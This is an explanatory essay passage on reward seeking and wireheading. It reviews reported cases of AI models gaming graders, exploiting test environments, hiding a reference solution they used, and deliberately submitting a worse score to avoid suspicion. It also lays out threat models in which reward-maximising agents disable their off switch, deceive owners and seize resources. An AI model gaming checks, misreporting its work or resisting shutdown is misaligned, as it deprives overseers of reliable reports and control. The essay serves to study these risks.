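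The o3 checkpoints aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the main result. Apollo has published the documents, which other groups could use to repeat the work on open models, but no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

### Approval as an end or as a means

According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the results don't show whether the late checkpoint seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means, though the team thinks current models probably seek it as an end.

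The post suggests telling the difference by changing what a model believes the grader can do to it. One copy of the robot might learn that owners scrap robots with low scores, and another that nobody uses the scores. The second copy would stop using lemon polish if it had wanted high scores only to avoid being scrapped, but would keep using it if it wanted the inspector's approval as an end.

More than two goals could explain why a model follows its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model might want high reward on its current task, strong reinforcement of each separate action, or to be deployed. Any of these could make it follow the grader if it believed that companies deploy the high-scoring models. The goals would lead to different behavior if the company planned to deploy a model that had failed its tests, because a model that wanted deployment would then have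 a reason to fail.

### Is the late checkpoint a reward optimizer?

Turner's first prediction fails if ordinary training by reward produces a system that, across varied tasks, picks reward over the task more than 70% of the time and also tries to influence the reward signal.

The promise experiment comes closer to this than the figure of 87% suggests. Breaking the promise completes the code, so in that condition the reward and the task favored the same action. In the other condition, where the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it left the code unfinished 91% of the time, even though, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the job done. In both conditions it usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, though the documents only described what the grader rewarded and nobody had told it to obey the grader. In a separate example, a user asked the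 late checkpoint for an odd number while a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

However, a model that keeps a promise and leaves its code unfinished hasn't clearly chosen reward over the task, because the supervisor asked for the promise and keeping it is arguably part of the job. The results on coding style don't show that choice either, since the model can satisfy the grader's taste and still write code that works. The two honesty tests cover a narrow range of tasks, and the odd-number example is another transcript that the researchers picked. In their wider set of tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run took actions aimed at the grader about 40% of the time, well below 70%. Most importantly, the late checkpoint in these belief experiments lied to a supervisor inside the task, but it didn't alter its score or deceive whatever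 assigned the score.

So Turner's prediction still holds, but not because the late checkpoint had the kind of goal that would make it refuse to wirehead. A robot that wants the inspector's approval has a reason to fool him, but it might refuse to forge the log, since a forged entry isn't approval. Højmark and colleagues' documents don't separate a desire for the grader's approval from a desire for the recorded score, because either would lead a model to do what the grader rewards. A further experiment could teach a model about a bug that records full marks for work the grader has rejected, then test whether the model uses it.

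## Reward-directed behaviour observed in working systems

Doug Lenat's program Eurisko consisted largely of rules, each with a value that depended on the discoveries it had contributed to. The rules could also modify the program, including the records of which rule had discovered what.

### Eurisko's two shortcuts

In a 1983 paper, Lenat describes a new rule in his program that quickly reached nearly the highest possible value. At first he couldn't see what it was doing so well. He then found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

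The rule was parasitic: it contributed nothing, but its value depended on other rules continuing to make discoveries, so Eurisko as a whole kept working. On the nights when Eurisko did nothing, the whole program had stopped because it had changed its values. In the paperclip example, the parasitic rule is like setting the counter to a million, and the idle program is like rewriting the goal so that an empty warehouse scores well.

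Neither case required a desire for reward. Eurisko favoured rules with high values, so a rule that happened to credit itself gained influence, much as REINFORCE strengthens whatever the policy did before a high score. Lenat found this cheating hard to prevent because the rules could modify any ordinary safeguard he wrote. The protected code he later added removed the opportunity to cheat but didn't give Eurisko a goal that would have made it refuse. Both stories are anecdotes from the program's creator, so they show that these things can happen but not how often.

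### Cheating on software tests

Today's language models can't usually rewrite their own values, but they can often access the process that scores them. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR considers a model to be cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

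The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimates below include 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
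| Discard them | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Every attempt it collected on several informative long tasks involved cheating, so discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for those tasks.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol wanted reward. A model that steals the expected answer hasn't tampered with the scorer, so Turner would call this specification gaming. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. But NIST, the US standards agency, cites an earlier observation by METR's researchers that other models modified the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score, often successfully. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test seemed to be mainly trying to understand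 how the test's scorer worked.

### Reasoning about a grader that nobody mentioned

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for signs of an interest in graders in models' written reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), their post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, studies part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. One task asks the model to fill in a private survey about possible upgrades and then give a copy of its answers to a safety board. A late checkpoint reasoned that it had to choose its answers to the board "to maximize final reward", and looked for whichever answer would produce the verdict "CORRECT".

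Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of ability as well as tests of alignment. The model said it suspected an alignment test in 2% of samples from the alignment tests early on and 20.6% later, but never in the tests of ability, so learning to spot alignment tests doesn't explain the whole increase. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain it either, since in one task metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also became more likely to search its surroundings for a grader that it assumed was there.

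However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments. In the survey task, the rate of misaligned answers ended about where it started. The model may have been thinking about reward and earning it by doing the work, or its remarks about reward may have had little effect on what it did. The belief experiments with o3 count against the second explanation, at least for late checkpoints in the situations they covered, because changing what the model believed about the grader changed its behaviour. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay, questions whether the published example transcripts show metagaming at all.

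Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the testing report released with the model, describes similar reasoning in an early version. The task was to add a post to a shop's social media schedule, and the user wanted the hashtag kept out of the main text. The model reasoned about what "the grader" would look for, reread the instructions, and listed the likely checks, such as the discount code, the link and the absence of hashtags. Nobody had mentioned a grader, though the bare computer with a single usable application was a hint that this wasn't an ordinary user's request.

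The list matched what the user had asked for, so asking what the grader would check amounted to asking what the user wanted. In a more worrying case, a user asked the model to keep a lesson hidden until a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be behind and thought about how to satisfy the grader, when it could have asked the user what to do. This reasoning is useful for getting a good mark, but a real customer needs to know that the date is wrong.

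Anthropic found these cases concerning because they imply that the early version saw itself as putting the appearance of success ahead of actual success. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model, which also behaved better overall than earlier models.

### Awareness that models don't put into words

A model's internal activity can represent its grader even when its text doesn't mention one. To look for such cases, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates this activity into short descriptions. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the training of Opus 4.8 and applied the tool at 50 random points in each. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading,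 a second check classified the model as adapting its behaviour to game the grader.

If the method wrongly flagged just one point in a thousand, then with 50 points per episode it would flag about 5% of episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049) even if the model had never thought about a grader. That error rate is hypothetical, and Anthropic has some evidence from other early experiments that the tool isn't simply hallucinating. But the company doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, and says the true rate could also be higher than 5% because so little of each episode was examined.

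A model can know about a grader without trying to please it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test of whether this awareness affects behaviour. The researchers recorded the network's activity after the words "The Assistant is writing code:" and after longer versions that added, for example, that the assistant would be graded or was exploiting an AI judge. The difference between two recordings gives a direction in the network's activity that roughly corresponds to awareness of a grader. The researchers then suppressed this direction while the model worked on coding tasks with graders they considered easy to exploit.

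The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, to point out its own good conduct, and to say that it had followed the user's instructions. Graders also gave its behaviour less reward. The code changed much less than the way the model presented it.

This is better evidence than a transcript because the researchers intervened instead of only observing. It suggests that part of the reward depended on the model having some representation of a grader. But one of the longer prompts described a "style" that exploits the judge, so suppressing that direction might directly discourage showy writing, whatever the model believes about graders. Anthropic also ran these analyses on a version of the model that differs in important ways from the one it released.

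The model's awareness of graders grew during training in easily exploited environments, but was low when Anthropic's staff used the model for their own coding. When the researchers edited the training prompts to look more like real use, the habits of presentation became less common and the reward fell, but awareness of graders fell only modestly. So something else about the training prompts must also encourage these habits.

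One training transcript shows the more exploitative kind of awareness. A coding agent noticed that the history of the code it was working on contained the reference solution. Nothing forbade it from looking, and it used the solution to decide how to write its own. It justified this as ordinary engineering and didn't mention the solution in its report to the user. As it justified this choice, Anthropic's tool described the agent as needing its reasoning to look like "good engineering practice" and not just like matching the grader. The tool can invent details, so its description may not match the agent's actual reasoning.

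### Four readings of a stated wish for reward

Turner argues that a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" could mean at least four things:

- **Loose wording.** It writes "reward" where a person would say "doing well".
- **Imitation.** It repeats the way it has read that AI systems think.
- **Reward as a means.** It wants reward for the sake of something else that reward helps it achieve.
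- **Reward as an end.** It wants reward for its own sake.

Only a model that wants reward as an end would contradict his 2022 claim about what training produces.

Loose wording is a good explanation of the transcript about hashtags, and it fits Schoen and Nitishinskaya's observation that o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. But it doesn't explain why the model searched for a grader. One of their comparisons also counts against this explanation. They told the model that it was taking a test, and that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it got a high score in one version or a low score in the other. Over the course of training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the version where a high score would block deployment, which gave the model a reason to fail on purpose. If the model had only picked up a habit of talking about tests, the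 increase should have appeared in both versions.

The evidence on whether o3 was imitating what it had read about AI is mixed. As training went on, it increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, which aren't standard terms in stories about AI. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no instance in which the model took on the persona of a villain. But it used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with evaluation or AI safety. In five of their tests it mentioned Redwood more often than OpenAI, which suggests that it was drawing on what it had read about safety research. Such reasoning became more common during training, but that doesn't rule out imitation, because training could lead a model to think of itself as a smart AI and then, as Turner suggests is possible, to act out the stereotype of the reward-seeking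 AI.

It's much harder to tell whether a model wants reward as a means or as an end. The released version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples from the test where a high score would block deployment, compared with 1.7% at the end of its capabilities training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think it acted at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or abilities. A model that fails a test on purpose to protect its future isn't treating the score on that test as an end. It could still want reward over the longer run, or believe a hidden grader approves of failure.

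Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that also gave up part of its score. It gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic lists this among instances of covering up wrongdoing. An agent that cared only about getting the highest logged score on this task would have submitted the perfect answers if it expected nobody to check. The model's choice makes more sense if it cared about what a reviewer would conclude, or about what would happen to it if it got caught. But it might equally have expected a reviewer to cancel a perfect score, in which case a slightly lower one was the best it could get.

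### Busy instead of idle

Olds's rats kept pressing the lever and neglected food, and Eurisko sometimes did nothing all night. Most of the recent cases look very different. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote exploits, o3 searched for graders, and the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic studied polished the presentation of its code. Some of these shortcuts save work on the task, but finding and using them takes effort. Unlike Eurisko, these models could not change their values to make idleness score well. Graders also usually give no reward for an empty answer, so even a model whose only goal is reward has a reason to keep working.

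Anthropic describes cases in which Mythos 5 stopped early. A user asked it to search a collection of papers exhaustively and to take its time. It ran a single search, said there were no relevant papers, and gave up. Its text didn't explain why, but the internal descriptions mentioned running out of its budget of tokens (units of text), although a counter showed that 2.43 million remained. In a long code-optimisation session, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned tiredness before the model decided to stop.

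In these cases the model stopped working but was not wireheading. There is no sign that it had secured a high score before it stopped, and in the search task it was most likely wrong about its budget. Counting idle agents to find wireheaders would wrongly include this model and miss GPT-5.6 Sol, which kept working but directed much of its effort at the test's weaknesses.

### What the published cases leave out

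Researchers search for these cases and publish the striking ones. Anthropic, for example, used another model to filter the training transcripts that its monitors flagged most strongly, and its staff reviewed the most concerning ones by hand. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it gives little evidence of how common they are. The rates are low where researchers have measured ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding tool inside the company, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. They counted only what models wrote down, and results from Højmark and colleagues suggest that this misses a lot. The two o3 checkpoints that took actions aimed at the grader about 40% of the time wrote down reasoning about it in only 30–32% of transcripts.

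A fall in visible misbehaviour is also ambiguous. In a task that tempts o3 to falsify records, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released version, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or just not to mention the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on how to tell which happened.

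METR draws a similar conclusion from GPT-5.6 Sol. It is somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly, because monitoring that catches this would probably also catch worse behaviour. METR could become more worried if future models cheated much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI, which had a stake in the result, supplied some of the information for METR's post and had to approve it before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

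Wireheaded models that get full reward for doing nothing could be missing from the record simply because developers would see such a model as a failed training run, fix the grader and start again. We therefore can't tell from released models how often training produces one.

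## What evolved creatures show: simulated evolution and the experience machine

Living animals, like released models, are what remains after selection has removed most of the failures. They are still useful evidence because they are the only minds known to have been through long competition, and researchers can ask people whether they would accept a false reward. Evolution has no intentions, so wireheading in an animal means getting a reward without the survival or reproductive benefit that made the reward system spread among its ancestors.

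### From reflexes to caring about others

Tomasik describes a sequence in which animals choose their actions in increasingly sophisticated ways. The simplest animals have reflexes, such as pulling a limb away from heat. A reflex involves no reward, so the animal has nothing to fake.

More complex animals learn from reward and punishment. A crayfish shocked in one part of its tank learns to avoid that part, but it has no deeper model of how the tank works. Tomasik thinks such animals rarely fake their rewards because they don't know how. They may still find a drug by accident, but if the drug is common where they live, evolution will eventually favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. Boredom also protects them, because without it an animal might exploit one source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst. Olds's rats would have starved at the lever, which suggests these defences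 can fail against a reward their ancestors never encountered.

At the next stage, animals have beliefs about how the world works, and some of their rewards depend on those beliefs. An animal feels relief when it believes it is safe from a predator, even if nothing it sees or hears has changed. In principle, it could reward itself by changing the belief. But Tomasik points out that no nerves run from the brain's control centres to the connections that store beliefs, so an animal can't escape its fear by deciding to believe that it is relaxing on a beach. People sometimes get around this through wishful thinking, or by joining a cult because they expect its members to convince them.

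This is protection by lack of access, like the protection Lenat gave Eurisko when he moved the code that judged success. It wouldn't help a machine that could edit its own memory.

Finally, some animals care about others. Tomasik writes a parent's utility function as

utility = own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all three have a happiness of 10, which gives the parent a utility of 20. A machine offers to raise the parent's happiness to 15, but the neglected children would fall to 4 each. The parent expects a utility of 15 + 2 + 2 = 19 and refuses. If the machine offered 17, the total would be 21 and the parent would accept. The paperclip agent ignored fake numbers of any size, but this parent will accept a large enough increase in happiness, because part of what the parent wants is to be happy.

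Tomasik calls his argument speculative and offers no experiments. Simulations can test one part of it, namely what kind of reward evolution favours.

### Simulations of evolved reward

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether creatures could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains their method. Each simulated creature inherits the starting weights of two neural networks. The action network determines what the creature does, and the evaluation network rates the results. During the creature's life, learning adjusts the action network to get better ratings, but the evaluation network changes only between generations. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of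 the simulation.

In a world like this, a creature whose evaluation network favoured standing still would learn to stand still, and would probably starve. Selection would remove it even if nobody noticed the mistake. But the creatures couldn't alter their own evaluation networks, so the simulation doesn't show whether any would have refused to.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) measured more directly which rewards selection would favour. They tested every reward function on a long list instead of evolving them. In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary from life to life. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step and adds one point to its fitness, the stand-in for reproductive success. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a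 drink, the agent has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

The agent learns from its reward, not its fitness. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was as follows:

| Agent's state | Reward | Fitness gained |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 | 0 |
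| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 | 1 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 | 1 |

The best function that rewarded the agent only for eating, the obvious choice, did very poorly. Many functions that also took thirst into account beat even the best function that gave one value for hunger and another for its absence. All the functions that beat it penalised a hungry agent for being thirsty. The ideal penalty was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows of the table, and only a narrow range around it worked well.

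A reward for water can easily be too strong. Suppose a function gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't thirsty and 0 otherwise. An agent that stood at the water and drank whenever it got thirsty would collect the reward on about ten steps in every eleven, but would never eat. Singh and colleagues found functions that rewarded water too strongly. Their agents avoided thirst far more of the time than the best agent did, but ate too seldom. These agents are the simulation's nearest equivalent to Olds's rats, and they were on the list before the researchers selected anything.

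The second experiment put food in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself, compared with ordinary hunger. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, and was ready as soon as the food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating could not start learning to open them until then.

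So the best rewards tracked proxies for survival as well as survival itself. During the first half of its life, the box agent worked steadily for a reward that brought it no fitness. The proxy increased fitness only because food eventually arrived, as it had in every life the researchers used to choose the reward. If the food had never come, the agent would still have been rewarded for opening boxes.

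The winning agents also didn't need a world-directed goal. In the first experiment, their reward depended on their own hunger and thirst, and they went to the food and water because that was the only way to change those states. If such an agent had a switch that turned off its hunger, it would learn to use the switch as soon as it tried it. Singh and colleagues point out that an animal's reward signals always come from inside the animal, for example its dopamine system. Selection can therefore produce a creature that works hard for food and water but would wirehead if it could.

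### Nozick's experience machine

People do know about ways to fake their rewards, and philosophers have discussed an extreme one for fifty years. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that stimulates the brain to give a person any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person floats in a tank with electrodes attached and believes it's all really happening. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

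Nozick thinks we wouldn't plug in, and gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. And the machine confines us to a reality that people have made. In a later version, Nozick describes a happy man whose friends and critics only pretend to admire his work, and whose partner and children only pretend to love him. The man wants the love and admiration to be real, and he is happy only because he thinks they are.

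This is close to the refusal argument, with a person in place of the chess machine. Tomasik uses the same example and says people refuse because they could no longer look after their families or contribute to society once in the tank. Nozick tried to exclude that reason by stipulating that everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version of the scenario, and 71% of participants refused the machine.

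About a third of the students who refused in Weijers's study gave reasons that ignored Nozick's scenario, such as a worry that the machine would break down. If we drop those 22 or so students, about 44 of the remaining 57 (77%) still refused, so ignoring the scenario doesn't explain the result.

Others said that they had responsibilities, or that a girlfriend would be sad. Philosophers count these answers as errors too, because Nozick was asking what makes a life good for the person living it. But we should include them when we ask why people don't wirehead, because a man who refuses the experience machine for his girlfriend's sake has the kind of goal directed at the world that the refusal argument depends on.

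### Waking up in the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to enter the experience machine because they are attached to the life they already have. In his reversed version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you want to be unplugged.

If people simply valued reality over pleasant illusion, most of them should say yes. De Brigard published his results in 2010, and Weijers and others followed with variations:

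| Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 16% |
| Enter the machine, shorter version (Hindriks and Douven) | 29% |
| Take a pill that gives pleasant experiences (Hindriks and Douven) | 53% |
| Stay in the machine when real life is worse (De Brigard) | 88% |
| Stay when real life is unlike the life you know (De Brigard) | 59% |
| Stay, in a similar scenario (Smith, 2011) | 71% |
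| Advise a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine to connect (Weijers) | 55% |

People often quote the 88% result as showing that only 13% would choose reality. It comes from just 24 American students, and in their scenario leaving the machine meant a worse life. The 59% result comes from a fairer test, and Smith's survey, which found 71%, comes closest to replicating it. Smith surveyed people of varied backgrounds in two countries, so the result isn't limited to De Brigard's students, though he also put more emphasis on having to start life again.

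There's good evidence outside philosophy for status quo bias, the tendency to stick with the current state of affairs. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two American samples of just over 300 people each, found strong support for it in three of the four decisions it tested. This bias and a concern for reality push people in opposite directions in De Brigard's scenario, but in Nozick's they both push people to refuse, so we can't tell from a refusal which was responsible.

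Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his time in the machine. Of 77 students, 55% favoured connecting, but the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the result is consistent with an even split. In an earlier study, 60% of 124 students said the stranger should connect when he had already spent half his time in the machine, compared with 48% of 93 when he hadn't. That suggests familiarity matters, but the difference is on the edge of statistical significance.

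However, status quo bias doesn't fully explain the results. In De Brigard's fairer version, 41% chose to give up everything familiar for a real life they knew almost nothing about. Some may just have been curious, but the figure is hard to explain if nobody cares about reality. The other 59% may not all have been biased. Smith objected that leaving the machine meant losing one's relationships, and Weijers accepts that this may have exaggerated the effect. Someone who stays for friends she knows to be simulated isn't choosing pleasure over everything else, but it's unclear whether her goal is directed at the world.

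The pill is an even better comparison with wireheading because it changes how people feel without giving them false beliefs about their surroundings. Someone who takes it can still go to work and raise children. More people accept it, which makes sense because an agent with goals in the world has no objection to a false reward that doesn't interfere with those goals. But according to the encyclopedia, changes in wording can greatly affect such answers, so the rise from 29% to 53% may have other causes.

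Later studies haven't settled the matter. Löhr (2018) found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the machine. Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future to aim for. That was the lowest support in any of these surveys, and the scenario was the one most like Olds's lever. But people may judge a future for everyone by moral standards they wouldn't apply to a choice about their own lives.

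All of these answers are to imaginary offers, and people might choose differently if offered a real machine. The surveys suggest that many people have some goals a false reward wouldn't satisfy, though fewer than the 84% who refused Nozick's machine.

### Descendants of survivors

Tomasik asked the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber whether AIs were likely to wirehead. Schmidhuber replied that the ones that don't would be the ones to survive, and that he knew many examples of intelligences that refuse to. If those intelligences are people, his point about survival makes them weaker evidence about minds in general. People descend from ancestors who didn't wirehead, at least not before having children, so we should expect people to refuse even if most other minds wouldn't.

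Suppose a woman turns down the experience machine because she loves her children. A goal directed at the world explains her choice. But parents who loved their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, so selection may explain why she has that goal. Both explanations can be true, and we can't infer from her refusal how often a mind without such ancestors would have goals like hers.

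Studying newborns wouldn't help, because a baby inherits drives that selection has been shaping for millions of years, whereas a robot straight from the factory hasn't yet faced a customer.

New temptations come closer to a test, because evolution has had little time to shape how people respond to them. Tomasik notes that society is moving somewhat towards wireheading, with junk food, video games, and sex with birth control. Yet most people still turn down heroin. This mixed record suggests that people's goals protect them from some new temptations but not others. But selection still shaped those goals. To separate the effect of the goals from the effect of selection, researchers would need minds whose goals weren't shaped by selection, in a setting where nothing removes the minds that stop working.

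## Whether competition removes wireheaders or finds none to remove

Nobody has a supply of such minds, but a small population model shows what the two explanations disagree about.

### Where wireheaders come from and where they go

Suppose factories build each generation of robots by copying the last one, and make more copies of the robots that work well. A fraction μ of the copies of hard-working robots turn out to be wireheaders. Wireheaders leave a fraction *s* fewer copies than workers do, and all their copies wirehead too. If wireheaders make up a share *q* of one generation, their share of the next is

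q′ = [q(1 − s) + μ(1 − q)]/(1 − sq)

The brackets hold the copies of existing wireheaders plus the new ones, and the denominator is the total number of copies. The share stops changing once new wireheaders arise as fast as selection removes old ones. If μ is smaller than *s*, that happens at

q = μ/s

When *s* is 0.5, a μ of 0.01 leaves 2% of robots wireheading in the long run, and a μ of 0.00001 leaves 0.002%. Outward goals lower μ, because a robot that wants clean floors rarely starts to tamper with its reward. Competition raises *s*, because customers return idle robots.

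We can't tell from the long-run share alone whether competition is removing wireheaders or few arise in the first place. A μ of 0.01 with an *s* of 0.5 gives 2%, but so does a μ of 0.00001 with an *s* of 0.0005. Selection can't push the share below μ, though, because each generation includes newly arisen wireheaders even if no earlier ones were copied. So if wireheaders made up only 0.002% of all the robots ever built, μ could be no higher than 0.002%, however strong the competition. The count of all robots built would have to include those that customers had already returned.

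If *s* is zero, nothing removes wireheaders and their share rises towards 100%. It reaches half in about 69 generations when μ is 0.01, and in about 69,000 when μ is 0.00001.

The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured μ or *s* for AI systems. It also fits software badly in one respect, because a company trains an AI system once and runs it as a huge number of identical copies, so a "generation" is more like a product release than a birth. A 2% share would then mean that one release in fifty wireheads. If five companies each sold one system, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the five was a wireheader, and if one was, all its copies would be too.

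### A wireheader with an off switch

To argue that nobody would pay for a machine that fakes its own reward is to claim that *s* is large. That's right if wireheaders sit idle, but a robot that wants a high number in its log has a reason not to, since it gets no reward after its owner scraps it.

Suppose a robot has gained control of its log and gives itself a reward of 1 at every step (the numbers here are invented). If it idles and leaves the floor dirty, there is a 5% risk at each step that its owner will shut it down for good. It has two alternatives. It can spend ten steps securing itself, perhaps by disabling its off switch. During those steps it gets no reward and the risk stays at 5%, but afterwards the risk falls to 0.1%. Or it can keep cleaning, which reduces its reward by a tenth but keeps the owner content, so the risk is 0.1% from the start.

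With γ again as the discount factor, the three plans are worth

idle: 1/(1 − 0.95γ)

secure itself: (0.95γ)¹⁰/(1 − 0.999γ)

keep cleaning: 0.9/(1 − 0.999γ)

| Plan | Worth to a patient robot (γ = 0.99) | Worth to an impatient robot (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | About 17 | About 1.9 |
| Secure itself, then idle | About 49 | About 0.001 |
| Keep cleaning | About 82 | About 1.8 |

The impatient robot idles, because it gives a reward ten steps away less than a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. The patient robot does best by cleaning, followed by securing itself against its owner, then idling. Cleaning beats idling when γ is above about 0.69, while securing itself beats idling only when γ is above about 0.97, so cleaning requires far less patience.

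This is consistent with Africa and Ting's proof that manipulating the reward always beats working. The proof assumes that manipulation yields full reward at every later step, which is false when an owner can switch the agent off.

A robot that controls its log and still cleans the floor has tampered without wireheading. Customers have no complaints about it, so its *s* is close to zero. But it would stop cleaning once it believed nobody could switch it off.

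Competition therefore filters out idleness rather than the desire for reward. Suppose one copy in 10,000 turns out to be an impatient reward maximiser with an *s* of 0.5, and one in 10,000 turns out to be a patient one with an *s* of 0.01. In the long run, impatient ones make up about 0.02% of the population and patient ones about 1%, roughly fifty times as many.

Patience also affects how often wireheaders arise. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 per step by sweeping, and could earn 1 per step forever after an unrewarded three-step trip to the computer that stores its log. With γ at 0.5, sweeping is worth 1.2 and the trip 0.25, so the robot keeps sweeping. With γ at 0.99, sweeping is worth 60 and the trip 97, so it makes the trip. So among agents that plan for reward, patience can raise μ while lowering *s*.

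An agent that can't yet tamper with its reward may work well until it can, because good work is how it earns reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a grizzly bear that plays a trainer's games for fish until it realises it can take the fish. The paper argues that even the possibility of future tampering would give a reward-maximising agent strong reasons to preserve itself and to deceive the people in charge.

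*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers maximally patient agents, which maximise their average reward over time. It concludes that they would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. It also suggests, explicitly as speculation, that they would tend to seek nearly all available resources.

### The camera and the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) contains the most detailed argument that a wireheader would stay busy. Cohen and Hutter explain it in an article reprinted by The Decoder, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent, which tries to raise the number.

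The box removes the usual worry that designers might reward the wrong thing, since its number is always right. But the agent's experience fits two theories equally well. Its reward might follow the number on the box, or it might follow the number the camera records. A rational agent would test this if it could do so with little effort, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the theory about the box. From then on, the agent would try to control what the camera records.

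Whether the test is worth running depends on the agent's patience. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.6, the paper shows 1, and a one-step test earns nothing if the reward follows the box. With γ at 0.99, the agent should run the test if it thinks the chance that its reward follows the camera is more than about 1.5%. With γ at 0.5, the threshold is about 43%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a patient agent could end up wireheading even if it was nearly certain at first that its job was to improve the world.

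The next part of the argument bears directly on *s*. An agent that has taped a 1 over its lens has nothing left to gain in the current step, but asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might still damage the camera later. More energy can always reduce these risks a little, so Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and to build a fortress around its camera. Competition wouldn't necessarily remove a wireheader that acts this way.

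Cohen and colleagues consider several remedies, including myopia, where the agent cares only about rewards in the near future. A myopic wireheader wouldn't bother with a fortress. But if it can reach its reward quickly, it will sit idle on a dirty floor, so customers would return it and keep its patient rival.

It may also be hard to make a system myopic by rewarding it promptly. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen points out that dog trainers don't control the program running inside the dog. The dog has to be in the same room as its trainer to get a treat, so it will probably plan ahead to be there, even if every treat comes right after a trick.

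### Objections to the fortress

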